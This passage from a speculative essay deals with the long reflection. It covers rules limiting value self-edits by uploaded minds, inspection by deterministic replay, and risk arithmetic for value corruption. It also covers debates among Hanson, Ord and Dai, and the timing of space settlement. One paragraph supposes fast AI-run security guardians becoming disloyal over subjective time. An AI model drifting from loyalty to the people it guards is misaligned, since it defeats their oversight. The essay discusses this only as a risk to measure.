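All four rules depend on being able to detect a private edit. An inspector could compare Ines with the copy she saved in January, but everything she has learned since then will have changed her too. A better test is possible if her mind runs as a deterministic program, one that always gives the same result from the same starting point and inputs. The inspector could restart the January copy, feed it a complete record of what Ines has seen and heard, and check whether it ends up in the state Ines is in now. If it doesn't, something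 else has altered her.

But replaying a year takes as much computing as living it. She may also experience the year again, since Bostrom and Shulman think running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. Inspectors could instead replay a random 5% of her days, which would give them a 5% chance of catching a one-minute edit. If the edit would earn her an extra 30,000, the fine would have to be more than 600,000 for her to lose on average.

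A full record of someone's life is also a grave threat to privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has complete access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories. Anyone could examine its code. This would work on computers that the authorities know about, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

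A ban on self-editing would also leave legal ways to get the same result. Ines could spend ten years in a simulated city without animals, or hire an assistant to talk her out of her concern for them. Someone who couldn't edit herself could build a new mind with the values she wanted and leave it her money. A rule on editing therefore needs a matching rule on creating minds, or people will create new minds instead of editing their own.

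A ban might also block edits that reflection needs. If Ines has a fault that makes flattering arguments seem sound to her, she may not be able to reason her way out of it, because she would be using the same faulty judgment. The forum essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that even a long reflection can't avoid changing the foundations of people's values. For example, a generation that grows up without war will value many things differently. A ban on value edits wouldn't forbid raising children in peace, so it wouldn't keep values as they are. The essay recommends aiming for as few changes as possible.

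Licensing edits leaves room for repairs, but the licensing agency's own values can steer the whole society. Suppose 10,000 people apply for edits, half wanting to care more about animals and half wanting to care less. If the agency approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, 4,000 people will care more and 1,000 will care less. The officials may have judged every case sincerely and still have shifted the society towards their own view.

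A society could take the vote away from people who edit their own values, so that a meat company couldn't buy an election by paying people to edit themselves. Bostrom and Shulman accept that two beings with the same moral status can sometimes have different political rights, and they mention limiting the power of illegally mass-produced copies. But an upload who had edited away a crippling self-hatred would lose her vote too, which would give people like her a reason to hide the edit or go without it. Edited minds could also still own most of the wealth and dominate public discussion. If nine people in ten edited themselves, the remaining tenth would govern everyone else, whether or not anyone had planned it.

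Giving an unedited population the decisive say is the easiest rule to enforce, because inspectors need to check only that population. It resembles Christiano's community of people who change slowly. But members must be free to leave. If 1% leave each year and nobody replaces them, 37% remain after a century, and these will tend to be the people who find change least attractive. They would also have to resist persuasion from far cleverer minds.

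A commenter on Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed a related safeguard of holding the future to humanity's values as of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if nearly everyone later adopted values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But the commenter acknowledged that earlier civilizations with such a rule would probably have locked in the obedience of wives to husbands.

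The most promising combination may be to license edits, make copies of a mind share one vote, and give the unedited population a veto over irreversible steps only. A small, cautious group like this is poorly suited to deciding how a civilization should live, but it could reasonably delay the launch of a fleet of starships. If the group were too cautious, its mistakes would cause delays, which may do little harm. However, a veto can't prevent a gradual change that never comes up for a decision, so this arrangement still needs some limit on private edits.

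### How long must the rules hold?

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the rules fail and something irreversibly corrupts the society's values. The chance of getting through 1,000 years is then

0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
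| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The risk of an asteroid impact depends on calendar time, but the risk of coups, clever arguments and foolish edits probably depends on how much thinking and acting goes on. Minds that run 1,000 times faster than humans live through 1,000 years in one calendar year. If each of those years carries a 0.1% risk to their values, they have a 37% chance of keeping their values intact for one calendar year and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of keeping them intact for ten.

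Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about wars, revolutions and seizures of property. If one of these happens every fifty years of subjective time, a society running at 1,000 times human speed would have one every eighteen days, and a biological human who lived to eighty would have to survive about 1,600 of them. They conclude that human security would require an extraordinarily stable peace. They suggest that two rivals could enforce treaties using AI systems that they build together, or that the less sophisticated side designs and the other inspects.

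Reflecting slowly doesn't remove the risk if fast machines are in charge of security. Christiano's deliberating humans might think for 1,000 calendar years while their guardians lived through a million subjective years. For the guardians to have a 90% chance of staying loyal throughout, their risk of becoming disloyal could be no more than about one in ten million per subjective year. Error correction and regular returns to stored copies would help, but only if everyone agreed that the stored version was the right one.

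The risk can also keep falling if the society keeps improving its rules, as in Ord's existential security. The total risk is then roughly the starting yearly risk divided by the rate at which the yearly risk falls. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and falls by a hundredth of its current level each year adds up to 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, which leaves about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

### Would this take a world government?

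Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that no free society could carry out anything like a long reflection. The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument at length. He argues that many small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that society could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war, requires some coordination, but preventing all such changes for centuries would require so much more that he thinks it would amount to world government.

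The period of reflection might also never end. After centuries of discussion in a nearly static world, people might come to think a static world was ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. Hanson would accept slowing a few kinds of change for a limited time, but no more.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. Felix Stocker, whose essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* Hanson cites, doubts that people could start or sustain such a period. He also thinks people might have made irreversible decisions, such as altering human nature, before it began.

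Some participants in the forum discussion replied that most of human history was far more static than the present, and that a dull world would still be better than extinction or uncontrolled drift. Another argued that a long reflection could permit many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it forbade those that were irreversible even in principle and kept some commitment to seeking the truth. One reply was that almost everything except extinction is reversible if you ignore the effort and coordination required.

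Toby Ord makes a stronger reply in the comments on Dai's post. He says critics such as Hanson attack a straw man, because he and MacAskill never proposed banning all new technologies and choices until they were proved safe. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy.

Ord's reply works well for starships, because they are few and conspicuous, and a launch can be stopped without knowing what anyone is thinking. It works less well for value edits, which are numerous, private and easy to make, and which add up in the way Hanson describes. Saved copies make each edit reversible in principle, but if half the population had edited itself and liked the result, reversing the edits would mean forcibly rewriting millions of minds. A total ban would require the intrusive control that Hanson fears, while inspecting only the people who hold a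 veto would require much less.

### Safety first, or better people first?

Ord's plan puts existential security before reflection, an order Dai questioned in 2026. He thinks people are too flawed to keep themselves safe, because they are bad at long-term strategy, care more about status than they admit, and tend to propose partial solutions with too much confidence. He calls the remedy a Long Self-Correction and thinks humanity can be secure only once most of it is done. Until then, even a society that had dealt with every outside danger might drift into values it could never escape, or stop reflecting because it wrongly thought it had finished.

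Ord replied that he sees their two proposals as parts of the same thing. He still thinks his order is roughly right, and compares it to putting out the current fires and building good defences against new ones before sitting down to think. But he granted that it is a simplification to talk of removing every trap before reflecting. The reference entry *Long reflection* raises the similar difficulty that reducing risk and keeping moral options open often conflict, so they may not fit into two separate stages.

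Dai and Ord also agree about how moral progress has happened. Dai hopes to preserve the conditions in which people have somehow improved over a very long time, and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently. Ord wants to continue the same messy process and is wary of formalizing it, because that might make it easier to get stuck.

The arithmetic of falling risk suggests that neither safety nor correction has to be complete before the other begins. A little safety gives people time to correct some faults, and better people can then make themselves safer. Whether this works depends on how high the risk is at the start and how fast it falls. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a twentieth each year, a civilization has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the chance is about 37%. Dai is in effect more pessimistic about both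 the starting risk and its rate of decline, and nobody has measured either.

Self-editing could speed up moral correction, since people might remove in a day a fault that would otherwise take generations to overcome. But it also lets flawed people make their flaws permanent before they have noticed them. This is a reason to start with small edits that are easy to undo, and to leave any edit that affects a person's willingness to reconsider until much later.

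### When should it settle space?

Waiting to settle space appears to lose very little value. Christiano guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, so 1,000 years would lose about a millionth. Ord thinks it would take millions of years to lose an appreciable fraction. A 0.1% yearly risk of corruption is a million times larger than Christiano's figure, so a reflecting society's reason to hurry, if it has one, is that its own values may not last.

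Suppose that settling space immediately would achieve half of what is possible, and that each century of honest reflection halves the remaining shortfall. Suppose also that corruption loses everything. With these invented figures, the expected results are:

| Years of reflection before settling | Result if values stay uncorrupted | Expected result at 0.1% yearly risk | Expected result at 0.01% yearly risk |
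|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| 200 | 87.5% | 72% | 86% |
| 500 | 98.4% | 60% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 37% | 90% |

At the higher risk, the society should settle after about 200 years, and waiting 1,000 would be worse than not reflecting at all. At the lower risk, it should wait about 500 years. Better rules matter more than the date, because cutting the risk to a tenth of its level raises the best available result from 72% to 94%. A society with weak protection against corruption should therefore strengthen that protection before launching ships or beginning a thousand years of debate.

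The society also has to prevent anyone from leaving early. Otherwise, competition would favour sending ships as fast as possible, and some ships would soon be too far away to take part in further discussion. Christiano expects strong global coordination before people leave the solar system. If people have to decide everything in advance, he guesses the most likely single reason is that attack might be as easy as defence in space, which would let rivals destroy what they were fighting over. But he gives even more weight to the general advantage of keeping options open.

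Kao has suggested reflecting during the voyage instead, since travellers may spend thousands of years or more in transit with little else to do. That might suit slow minds on a ship that could still turn back. But a ten-year voyage at 1,000 times human speed would last 10,000 subjective years. If each of those years carried a 0.1% risk of corrupting the travellers' values, they would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of arriving with their values intact. They could avoid this risk by staying paused for the whole journey, but then they couldn't reflect on the way.
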